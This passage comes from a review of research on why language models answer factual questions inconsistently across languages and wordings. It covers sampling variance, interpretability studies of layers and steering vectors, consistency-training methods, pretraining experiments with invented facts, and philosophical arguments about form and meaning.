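Piratla and colleagues therefore took ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging over more answers steadily shrank the differences between languages. They estimate that the error was unbiased on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of mixed-language MMLU questions.

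The model of unbiased error also sets a minimum for confidence in the target language, meaning the probability of the most likely answer. If this probability is p in the source language, there are m possible answers, and γ is the target language's α divided by the source language's, then

target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^γ).

With four options, γ = 0.5 and a source confidence of p = 0.9, (1 − p) / p is 1/9, and its square root is 1/3. Multiplying by √3 gives 0.577, so the minimum is 1 / 1.577, or about 0.63.

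| Source confidence | Minimum target confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

High confidence in one language should therefore carry over to others. Agreement between languages rose with source confidence in the experiments, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because a barrier could produce the same trend. The model is likely to answer steadily in the source language when a fact is well known, and such a fact is also likely to appear in training text in the target language. The guarantee is much weaker for open questions, since with 1,000 possible answers, a source confidence of 0.9 guarantees only about 0.09.

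### How far to trust the 90% to 95%

These percentages measure agreement, and answers in two languages can agree but both be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of ECLeKTic questions correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages. Steadier answers could close this 10.9-point gap, but they would not supply the facts needed for the 40% of questions the model missed even in the source language.

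The estimates also depend on what counts as agreement. For ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues used software that turns the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers. They counted a question as unbiased if the averages for the two languages were about as close as correct answers usually are to each other. A looser limit would count more questions as unbiased, and the software may give similar numbers to different years or names.

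The formula they used for mixed-language MMLU counts most disagreements as only part of a mismatch. Suppose A makes up 60% of the answers to the original question but 40% of the answers to the mixed version, where B is the most common answer. The most common answer has changed, but the formula counts only 0.2 of a mismatch, because A's share fell by 0.2. If disagreements count as 0.4 on average, an estimate of 95% means that the most common answers differ on one question in eight.

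Questions that ask for a year allow a stricter check, because a program can compare the years exactly. For three of four models, accuracy in the target languages rose as Piratla and colleagues averaged over more answers, until it no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. This is better evidence that the answers were unsteady, but only about 70 questions ask for a year, so the test could miss a moderate gap. An average close to the right year also doesn't necessarily show that the model knew it, because a model that only guessed that Kreeda Bharti was a modern organization might also scatter its answers around the late twentieth century.

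The results may not apply to languages with little training text. Mixed-language MMLU covers only five European languages. Piratla and colleagues compared high- and low-resource languages on ECLeKTic, but their low-resource languages were Hebrew and Indonesian, which have far more text than Yoruba or Quechua.

### Repeating the question or changing its language

Piratla and colleagues also tried adding translations of a question to the prompt, which they consider another way to reduce variance. With five translations, overall success on ECLeKTic rose by 3.5 to 5.1 points for the Gemini and GPT models and by 12 points, from 23.7% to 35.7%, for DeepSeek. But having DeepSeek translate the question into English before answering worked just as well (36.2%), so much of its gain may have come from understanding the question better. The added translations came from the benchmark and had been checked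 by people, and a user would not normally have them. With them, GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0% on Hebrew questions asked in Indonesian and Indonesian questions asked in Hebrew, although there are only about 60 such questions.

Diskind and colleagues compared repeating a question in the same language with answering it through another language. In their most successful method, the model first considers where the fact comes from, then chooses a language, translates the question, answers it and translates the answer back. For example, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied. It named the University of Buenos Aires when it went through English, but when it could choose the language, it went through Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. The table gives average accuracy on ECLeKTic.

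| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer in the language of the question | 38.4 |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6 |
| Reasoning in the language of the question, 13 attempts | 50.6 |
| Answering through English | 47.6 |
| Answering through a language the model chooses | 53.1 |
| Answering through a language the model chooses, 13 attempts | 59.3 |

One attempt through a chosen language did slightly better than 13 attempts in the question's language. The difference was larger on CLIKE, a test of facts that have Wikipedia articles in every tested language. A single attempt reasoning in the question's language scored 62.1%, a majority vote over 13 such attempts scored 61.2%, and one attempt through a chosen language scored 70.4%. Voting should have helped much more if unsteady answers were the whole problem. For these models, at least some facts are easier to reach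 through one language than another, even though all the tested languages are fairly well supported.

Answering through several languages also made answers more consistent. A direct answer in the language of the question matched the answer in another language 49.8% of the time. With attempts in a fixed set of languages and a vote, the figure was 74.1%. To see how much of this rise came from higher accuracy, Diskind and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They took the old method's consistency in each group and weighted it by the share of pairs that the new method had in that group:

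expected consistency = sum over the three groups of (old consistency in the group × new share of pairs in the group).

This gives 68.1%, so about 18 of the 24 points come from higher accuracy and 6 do not. Two right answers should always match, and a right answer should never match a wrong one, so unless the judge made mistakes, the other 6 points must come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. The method made the model repeat the same mistake in different languages more often, which makes it more consistent but no more useful to someone who needs the right answer.

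### How misreading fits in

In the mathematics tests by Kang and colleagues, misreading the question caused most of the gap in Swahili. This is compatible with errors on ECLeKTic being mostly unbiased, since ECLeKTic doesn't include Swahili. Piratla and colleagues also tested much larger models, and warn that their analysis may apply only to languages well represented in training text.

A misreading can also produce either kind of error. If a model always takes the Swahili word for "hour" to mean "minute", it will make the same mistake in every attempt, and a vote can't correct it. If it interprets the word differently each time, its answers will scatter. A high share of unbiased errors therefore doesn't explain why the answers vary, and Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes the higher variance.

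Difficulty with names is probably one cause of the gap between languages. When Piratla and colleagues translated questions but left the names in their source-language form, the gap for Gemini 2.0 models shrank by 60% to 70%. This fits with knowledge transferring more easily between languages that share a script. But a model doesn't always need to have seen a name in the language of the question. One model could say in nearly every language which body part of a goddess fell at Pavagadh, a place that web pages mention only in Hindi, English and Korean. Models also seem to represent many concepts similarly across languages, so a complete barrier between languages is unlikely.

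The most plausible explanation is that unsteady recall causes much of the gap between well-supported languages, that some facts are easier to recall in particular languages, and that consistent misreading matters more when a model knows the language poorly. Sampling the same Swahili questions many times, with and without an English translation, would test this directly.

### Training models to agree with themselves

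Asking several times takes more computation per answer, so some researchers instead train models to give the same answer in every language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English mathematics problems into the other training languages and solve each version 32 times. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share among all answers in all languages, so an answer with a 60% share received −0.5 and one with a 5% share received −3.0. The method needs no answer key, but it helps only if the most common answer is usually right.

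Average accuracy on MGSM rose by 7.8 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15.1 for the 7B model and 21.7 for the 14B model. Rewarding agreement may not account for the whole gain. Before training, the 14B model scored 75.2% in Spanish but only 48.8% in French, which suggests that it often failed to state its answers properly in French. Training it on English reasoning traces alone also raised the average, by 20.4 points, although its answers then took about three times as many tokens. In Swahili, the 7B model fell slightly, from 19.8% to 17.6%. This would make sense if it misread many of the problems, since rewarding agreement doesn't teach it what the words mean.

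Models can also recall a fact but answer in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) found that OLMo 2 sometimes gave the correct answer in English when the question was in another Latin-script language. Rewarding consistent recall generally helped the model answer in the right language but made the problem worse for proper names.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared four methods on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B. Three of them change the model through training. DCO trains it to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, EN-Align to prefer its English answer, and CALM to prefer the answer it gives in most languages. The table gives the average change in points over the three models, calculated from the paper's results. The consistency score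 covers the whole ranking of possible answers, not only the top choice. XCSQA tests common sense.

| Method | BMLAMA, consistency | BMLAMA, accuracy | MMMLU, consistency | MMMLU, accuracy | XCSQA, consistency | XCSQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCO | +16.3 | +15.7 | +9.8 | +1.4 | +11.1 | +4.5 |
| EN-Align | +11.6 | +9.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CALM | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

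DCO worked best, but on MMMLU it raised accuracy by little more than 1 point, compared with almost 10 points for consistency. CALM's results were weak partly because the answers it taught the models to prefer were correct only 39% to 60% of the time.

The improvements carried over poorly to other tests. Training on BMLAMA hardly changed results on MMMLU, but after training on XCSQA, which uses lettered options like MMMLU, DCO raised consistency on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points. The fourth method, INCLINE, adjusts the model's internal state while it answers. When the researchers fitted it on BMLAMA and applied it to Aya, consistency on MMMLU rose by 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing, because the model chose the same letter nearly every time.

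Some questions should have different answers in different languages. For example, the answer to whether to leave a tip in a restaurant should usually be yes in English and no in Japanese. Training with DCO and EN-Align did not consistently lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions of this kind. On open-ended questions about everyday life, DCO sometimes lowered accuracy in languages other than English, by up to 4.3 points for Gemma 3.

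## Inside the model and in its training

Asking a model the same question many times shows how consistent its answers are, but not where in its calculations the model loses a correct answer. Researchers look for that point by examining the calculations between the question and the answer. This requires full access to the model, so most researchers outside the AI companies study small open models. Researchers also mostly use short factual questions, because an answer of one or two words is easier to trace through the model than a long argument.

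### Reading and changing the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with each entry in its vocabulary to calculate how likely that entry is to come next.

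The logit lens makes this comparison before the last layer. Researchers take the hidden state after layer 20, for example, and rank the vocabulary as if no more layers followed. If "Ottawa" ranks first, the model has probably found the answer by then. If it doesn't, the answer may still be there in a form that only the later layers can turn into a word.

The logit lens doesn't show whether a part of the model affects the answer. To test that, researchers change the part and see what happens. In activation patching, they run the model once on a normal prompt and once on a corrupted prompt that makes it fail. They then copy the output of one component from the first run into the second and calculate how much of the damage this repairs:

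share repaired = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(normal) − P(corrupted)),

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If P is 80% in the normal run, 10% in the corrupted run and 17% after patching, the component repairs 7/70 of the damage, or 10%. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to its hidden states while it answers.

### From Ottawa to Toronto

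In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and to the much smaller BLOOM-560M in seven. Their test has 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals and official languages. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" ranked first in its middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto).

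To find out what the layers do, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of hidden states, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared a question, such as one about the capital of Canada, with three questions in another language: the same question, one about the capital of Spain, and one about the official language of Spain. In LLaMA2, the states for different kinds of question began to diverge around layer 9, which suggests that the model was identifying the kind of fact it needed. The states for the two capitals diverged from layer 12, as the model retrieved the particular answer. The states for the same question in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28, with a peak of about 0.8, and the model moved to the language of the answer only after that.

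The language that shows up in the middle layers depends on the training text. LLaMA2's training text was 89.7% English, and the top-ranked tokens in its middle and upper layers were mostly English even for Chinese questions. BLOOM's training text was 31.3% English, and its top-ranked tokens were a mix of English, French, Spanish and other Latin-script languages.

On questions that the models got wrong, the correct answer also rose in the ranking in the middle layers on average, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the errors arise in the switch to the target language. They support this with averages and selected examples, but don't report how often the correct answer ranked first in the middle layers when the final answer was wrong.

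If the last layers cause the errors, bypassing them should improve accuracy. For each language, the researchers fitted a linear function, f(h) = Wh + b, that estimates the final hidden state directly from an earlier one, such as the state at layer 30 of LLaMA2. Using this estimate raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. But accuracy on English questions also rose, by 3.7 points in LLaMA2 and 11.4 in BLOOM, although English answers need little or no translation. The gap between English and the average of the other languages shrank only from 10.8 to 9.8 points in LLaMA2 and grew from 4.2 to 7.7 in BLOOM. The shortcut therefore seems to correct a general weakness of the last layers more than a failure to switch languages. The gains may be slightly inflated, because accuracy was measured on all the facts, including those used to fit the function.

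### Two points of failure

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024, on 477 facts in each of Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. It answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model lost it in later layers, as in the Ottawa example. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not rank first at that layer, so most errors seem to arise earlier.

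The split depends on the layer. By the paper's counts, the correct English answer ranks first for 22% to 25% of wrong answers from layer 21 to layer 25, but for 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The jump at layer 26 may come from the matching rule, which counted a token as correct if it was part of the English answer, because many French and Spanish words begin with the same letters as their English equivalents. For about a quarter of the model's correct final answers, the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21, so either the model doesn't always go through English or the logit lens doesn't always detect it.

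Poor translation alone does not explain the late errors. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the answers from English, it got 56.1% right. Activation patching suggested that the same late layers contribute most in both tasks, but the cosine similarity of their activity in the two tasks averaged only 0.5. To steer the model toward its better way of translating, the researchers took its average hidden state on translation prompts, subtracted its average on factual prompts, and added the difference to its hidden state while it answered factual questions.

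A second vector, the model's average hidden state on prompts with five worked examples, is added at an early layer to target the earlier failure. For "The main religion in Thailand is", the word "religion" should rank first at the end of the prompt before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, this happened for 43.3% of English prompts but 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The table gives percent accuracy on test questions.

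| | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | French | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 36.2 | 61.3 |
| Translation vector | 24.7 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 58.9 |
| Recall vector | 36.3 | 31.5 | 29.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 72.2 |
| Both | 41.8 | 33.9 | 29.0 | 48.4 | 52.8 | 63.7 |

The two vectors together roughly double average accuracy outside English, from 20.1% to 41.2%. But the recall vector alone also raises accuracy in English by 11 points, so it does more than fix a problem with other languages. It may partly work by indicating what kind of text should follow. The prompts were unfinished sentences without examples, which a model can continue in many ways, and adding five worked examples helped even more than the vectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got 65% from the same model with three worked examples in *On the Entity-Level Alignment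 in Crosslingual Consistency*, although with different facts and more lenient marking.

Some of the prompts also look faulty. In the paper's list of examples, the Japanese sentence about elephants means "Elephants are classified biologically", which is already complete. In the Spanish sentence about the *Iliad*, the model has to name the language that "Greek" was originally written in. If the test itself contains many such prompts, some of the failures in the model's middle layers have little to do with recall.

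### Names in two languages

A model can use a fact from English text to answer a Japanese question only if it connects the Japanese name with the English one. Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using the same 2,619 facts in 17 languages as *Lost in Multilinguality*. They had each model translate the two names in every fact, such as "France" and "Paris". For each pair of languages, they called a fact aligned if the model translated at least one name correctly in at least one direction.

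When a fact was not aligned, meaning that the model failed to translate either name, the models recalled it correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. Failed alignment is therefore a strong sign that recall will fail too, but the stronger models rarely fail to align a fact. Gemma 3 12B, from 2025, aligned over 99% of the facts and still recalled only 64% of them in both languages, so most of its recall failures need another explanation. OLMo 2 1B, which its developers trained mainly on English, aligned 59% of the facts and recalled 12% in both languages.

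Poor alignment may not be the cause of these failures, because rare names are hard to translate and also tend to appear in poorly documented facts. Changing the prompt tests this more directly. Liu and colleagues added the English name of the subject after the original, as in "フランス (France)". Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B and from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B. This fits the finding by Piratla and colleagues that leaving names in their source-language form closes much of the gap on ECLeKTic. Adding the English name requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to supply it.

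### Concepts shared between languages

The logit lens can show a concept only as a token from the vocabulary, so English words in the middle layers don't prove that a model works in English. Other researchers look for features, recurring patterns of activity that correspond to a single concept. In its 2025 research, Anthropic asked Claude in different languages for the opposite of "small", and the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. English, French and Chinese shared some features.

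In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did similar tracing on models they had trained on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in the later layers. Models trained without any English had the same structure, so a shared set of concepts doesn't need English at its center, even if English dominates in a model like LLaMA2.

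### Rewording as a change in a function's input

Two wordings in the same language can also lead to different answers, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain this with calculus. They treat the part of a model above a given layer as a function. Its input is the hidden state h, and its output is the logarithm of the probability p that the next token is a particular token y. If two equivalent prompts have the hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

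log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient, which states how quickly the log probability changes when each number in h₀ changes. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a product can't be larger than the lengths of the two lists multiplied together, so

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

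If the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the hidden states are 40 apart, the limit on the change in log probability is 2. The probability of the token can then change by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 10% could fall to 1.4% or rise to 74%. But it may not change at all, so a high limit doesn't prove that the model is sensitive to wording. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, their dot product is zero, however far apart the states are.

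Nothing in training forces a model to place equivalent prompts close together. A model learns to predict the next token, and keeping track of a text's style and layout helps it do that. Liu and Chu measured the distances between equivalent prompts in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, none newer than 2024, using 12 prompt templates on multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit from rising.

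They contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the image network's lists of numbers to a length of 1, where no two can be more than 2 apart, and evidently did not scale the language models' lists. Without scaling, distances can grow simply because the numbers get larger in later layers. Two lists of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 63 apart, but only 0.63 apart when scaled to length 1. Large distances are therefore compatible with the high similarity between translations in LLaMA2's middle layers. Large distances also weaken the mathematics, since a straight-line approximation is only reliable for small differences.

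The most direct test copied the hidden state for one prompt into the run for the other. Without copying, the average difference in log probability in Qwen1.5 4B was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This confirms that the difference passes through these states, but the design almost guarantees some reduction because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge.

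Some of the templates end in "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token, while others end after the last option, where a model might reasonably begin a sentence. This difference may be one reason the template affected the models' raw scores for the next token more than the question did. Effects of this kind largely disappeared when Hua and colleagues let newer models write out their answers.

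In most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes in spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. The paper contradicts itself on whether reordering words or replacing them with synonyms has the larger effect, so it can't explain why synonyms lowered performance more than new sentence structures did in the tests by Kostić and colleagues.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) divides a model's output into contributions from combinations of input words. In "not good", for example, the two words together have an effect that neither has alone. Even when a rewording left the answer unchanged, 60% to 80% of the important combinations were unstable. This internal instability matters to a user only if it eventually affects an answer. Tests of 50 open models suggest that larger size, fine-tuning and worked examples make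 a model less sensitive to rewording, mainly by stabilizing combinations of only a few words.

### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers can't learn from a finished model how its languages became partly separate, because nobody knows exactly which facts it was trained on in which language. Training a new model on invented facts solves this problem. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used such facts in a 2024 study of how models store and retrieve knowledge. Later researchers also follow Allen-Zhu in teaching a fact in some wordings and testing it in a wording held back from training.

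In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models of about 2 million parameters on people's years and places of birth and death, written in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates. When a fact such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" appeared in only one language, they tested the model on it in an unseen template of that language and in the other language. Accuracy was over 99% on unseen templates in the same language, but ranged from 40% to 100% across languages, depending on the training data. So a model can recall facts almost perfectly in a new wording and still fail to use them in another language.

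Models transferred facts well between languages only if, early in training, they came to represent the same fact similarly in both. To measure this, Blum and colleagues divided the similarity of a fact's representations across languages by their similarity within one language. Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

Two properties of the data led the model to treat the languages separately. The first is how much the language of a text reveals about the answer. Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so a model can improve its guesses by noticing the language before it has learned any facts. When the researchers added new facts to even out how often each answer appeared in each language, transfer between the languages improved, even though they added no translations.

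The second factor is how easy the languages are to tell apart. Transfer improved when the models read text letter by letter instead of word by word, but less so if one language was in capitals and the other in lower case. This could explain why facts pass more easily between languages with the same script. In a version where no single token revealed the language, more varied templates also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not. However, the names, cities and years had the same spelling in both artificial languages, which makes transfer easier than between English and Arabic.

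Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed that help and used real text. They trained models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts, and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then fitted the equation

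accuracy in language A = α + β(A) × exposures in A + β(B) × exposures in B

and calculated 100 × β(B) / β(A), the value of seeing a fact in language B as a percentage of seeing it in A. The table gives the average of both directions.

| Training text | Parameters | Value of an exposure in the other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360M | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7B | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 360M | 1.9 |
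| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360M | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7B | −1.5 |
| English, and Arabic written with English tokens | 360M | 12.6 |
| English, and Arabic written with English tokens | 7B | 12.5 |
| English, and Russian written with English tokens | 360M | 23.3 |

The slightly negative values are measurement noise around zero. The two copies of English had the same grammar and vocabulary and differed only in their tokens' ID numbers, yet no facts transferred between them. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer. When matching tokens shared 20% of their embedding, the list of numbers the model starts from when it processes a token, the value was 8.6%. When they shared half, it was 82.7%. When their embeddings were identical only at the start of training, it was 78.6%, because training gradually moved the embeddings apart.

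Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic and Russian word with an English equivalent from a dictionary but kept the original word order and grammar. The benefit depended on meaning. For Arabic, the value of an exposure in the other language was 12.6% with the correct dictionary, 3.0% with a shuffled one, and −0.3% when the Arabic was only spelled in Latin letters. A shared script probably helps existing models because related words and names share tokens, not because of the letters themselves. Most of the value was lost even with the correct dictionary, so tokens are only part of the problem.

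The experiment makes transfer between languages harder than ordinary training does. No document appeared in both languages, whereas web text contains many translations and foreign names. An invented name in separate tokens also gives a model little basis for connecting the two versions, although the researchers repeated their main experiments with common human names. The straight-line equation may also understate transfer, because accuracy rises quickly over the first exposures and then levels off, so the facts shown 1,000 times largely determine the slope.

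*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tested real facts and found more transfer, but not much. The transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%, but the researchers would expect 26.0% without any transfer, so only about 14 points are evidence that English knowledge reached Persian. The model scored 24.4% on facts that it could not have carried over from English.

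## Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

Small models that learned an invented fact in English could rarely state it in Arabic. Some researchers conclude from failures of this kind that language models respond to the wording of a request without understanding what it means. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, turned this idea into an argument with a test attached. In outline, it runs:

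1. The same meaning can take different forms, such as an English sentence and its German translation.
2. Someone who understands the meaning, and knows that both forms express it, will give the same answer to both.
3. The model gives different answers to forms that it has itself produced as equivalents.
4. The model's understanding is therefore tied to the form.

### Frege's two names for Venus

In 1892 the German philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that we learn nothing from "The morning star is the morning star", while "The morning star is the evening star" states a discovery about the sky, even though both names refer to Venus. If the meaning of a name were only the object it refers to, the two sentences would be equally informative. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference, here the planet, from its sense, which is the way it presents the planet, as a light seen before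 sunrise or after sunset. Ohmer and colleagues use "sense" more loosely, for any wording or translation that keeps the reference the same.

Frege's distinction also shows why the second step needs the condition that one knows both forms express the same meaning. According to the criterion in *Frege's theory of sense*, two sentences differ in what they convey if a rational person who understands both could accept one and not the other. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a bilingual example. Pierre grows up in France believing "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors and concludes "London is not pretty", not realizing that London is the city he calls Londres. He contradicts himself across languages, but he understands both sentences as well as most speakers do.

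### Testing a model on its own translations

To meet the condition, Ohmer and colleagues had the model write the second version of each task. They reason that a model that translates a question into German should treat the question and its translation as equivalent. The model answers the original questions, translates or paraphrases them in separate requests, and then answers its own versions. Consistency is again the share of answers that match, whether or not they are correct.

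The 2023 study tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on two tasks. In PAWS-X, the model decides whether two sentences made of nearly the same words have the same meaning, for example one in which the Tabaci River flows into the Leurda and one in which the Leurda flows into the Tabaci. In XNLI, it decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives consistency in percent, first for all answers and then separately for questions the model got right or wrong in the original language.

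| Comparison | PAWS-X, all | PAWS-X, right | PAWS-X, wrong | XNLI, all | XNLI, right | XNLI, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, asked twice | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| English to German | 84 | 89 | 67 | 74 | 77 | 66 |
| English to Chinese | 76 | 78 | 71 | 67 | 71 | 57 |
| German to English | 86 | 92 | 72 | 63 | 83 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | 70 | 82 | 52 | 67 | 80 | 50 |

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, repeated the test with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using German, Italian, Dutch, Swedish and English paraphrases. They added simple facts, such as the birth years of writers, because a year leaves little room for differences in meaning. On questions about Olympic medals in downhill skiing, the model gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when an English question was repeated, but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased in English.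 Its accuracy on these questions was below 38% in every version.

### Bad translations or a changed understanding?

A poor translation could make the answers differ even if the model understood both versions. Ohmer and colleagues compared the model's translations with existing ones and found that quality was high except from Chinese to English. Answers were barely more consistent when the translations were better, with correlations of at most 0.09. In the 2024 study, keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than 3 points. Replacing the model's translations of the test sentences with the benchmark's own translations lowered consistency in six of seven cases.

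The researchers in the 2023 study also read all 329 English–German inconsistencies on PAWS-X and 664 on XNLI. They found no ambiguity, mistranslation or similar explanation in 78% of the PAWS-X cases and 86% of the XNLI cases. One XNLI pair lists jazz clubs in Culver City, Hollywood and North Hollywood and then says that Los Angeles has no famous jazz clubs. The model recognized the contradiction in English but not in German. The researchers suggest that German text may mention less often that Culver City is in Los Angeles. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hollywood is also part of Los Angeles.

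Another control changed only the instructions or only the test sentences and left the rest in the original English. The next table gives the results from Ohmer and colleagues' 2024 study, again as percent consistency. COPA tests common sense about causes and effects.

| New version | PAWS, instructions | PAWS, sentences | XNLI, instructions | XNLI, sentences | COPA, instructions | COPA, sentences |
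|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 89.5 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 87.0 |
| German | 77.8 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| Italian | 91.2 | 82.0 | 60.9 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 86.2 |
| Dutch | 86.4 | 83.3 | 77.9 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Swedish | 72.7 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 87.4 |

On XNLI, most of the inconsistency came from the instructions to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Rewording these instructions in English changed 36% of the answers. Every question in a language used the same translated instructions, so a single phrase could affect thousands of answers. The differences measured between languages may therefore depend more on the particular phrases than on the languages.

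Translating the sentences was about as disruptive as paraphrasing them in English, so the results are evidence that the model was sensitive to form, but not that a new language mattered more than new wording. The comparison is weaker because no one checked the paraphrased sentences. PAWS pairs differ only in small details of word order, which a paraphrase can easily erase.

The questions about writers and companies give the most direct evidence for an effect of language. GPT-3.5 usually did slightly better when the language matched the country. For Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 points above its average over all languages.

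### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and later studies have measured consistency in other ways. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, compares the questions a model answers correctly in the local language with those it answers correctly in English. Even for the best models, fewer than half of the questions answered correctly in at least one of the two languages were answered correctly in both. This figure may make the models seem less consistent than they are. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right in each language and 20 of them are the same, it has answered 40 different questions correctly, so the overlap is 20/40, or 50%, even though two thirds of its correct answers in either language carry over to the other.

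Elhady and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and language from Qwen2.5 7B. Its answers agreed more within a language than across languages, before and after training for consistency. Neither study had the model answer its own translations, so they don't measure how much the effect seen in GPT-3.5 has shrunk.

Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is informative only on tasks the model hasn't mastered, so repeating the test on a current model would require harder questions. They also accept that passing wouldn't prove understanding, because a model could have learned the right answers separately in each language.

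### How consistent are people?

The argument relies on a comparison of models with people, whose answers are supposed to depend on meaning. Ohmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that bilinguals' two languages have separate word forms but share their meanings. They also cite a 1990 study by Au and Glusman in which children accepted two names for one object if the names came from different languages, but not if they came from the same one. People therefore seem to treat translations as closer in meaning than synonyms. GPT-3.5 tended to show the opposite pattern on simple facts, with answers that matched more often across English paraphrases than across translations.

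This research is about how people store and learn words, and it doesn't establish that a bilingual person would answer every factual question the same way in both languages. Pierre is an example of someone who wouldn't. Some questions may also change meaning in translation. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Copilot gave conflicting answers to the same philosophical case in different languages. If a word such as "know" covers slightly different things in each language, both answers could be correct. That explanation hardly applies to questions about simple facts, such as a writer's year of birth.

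Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares their findings with its own tests of a model that labels text. Restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while using synonyms made a difference of about 3 points, which could be chance.

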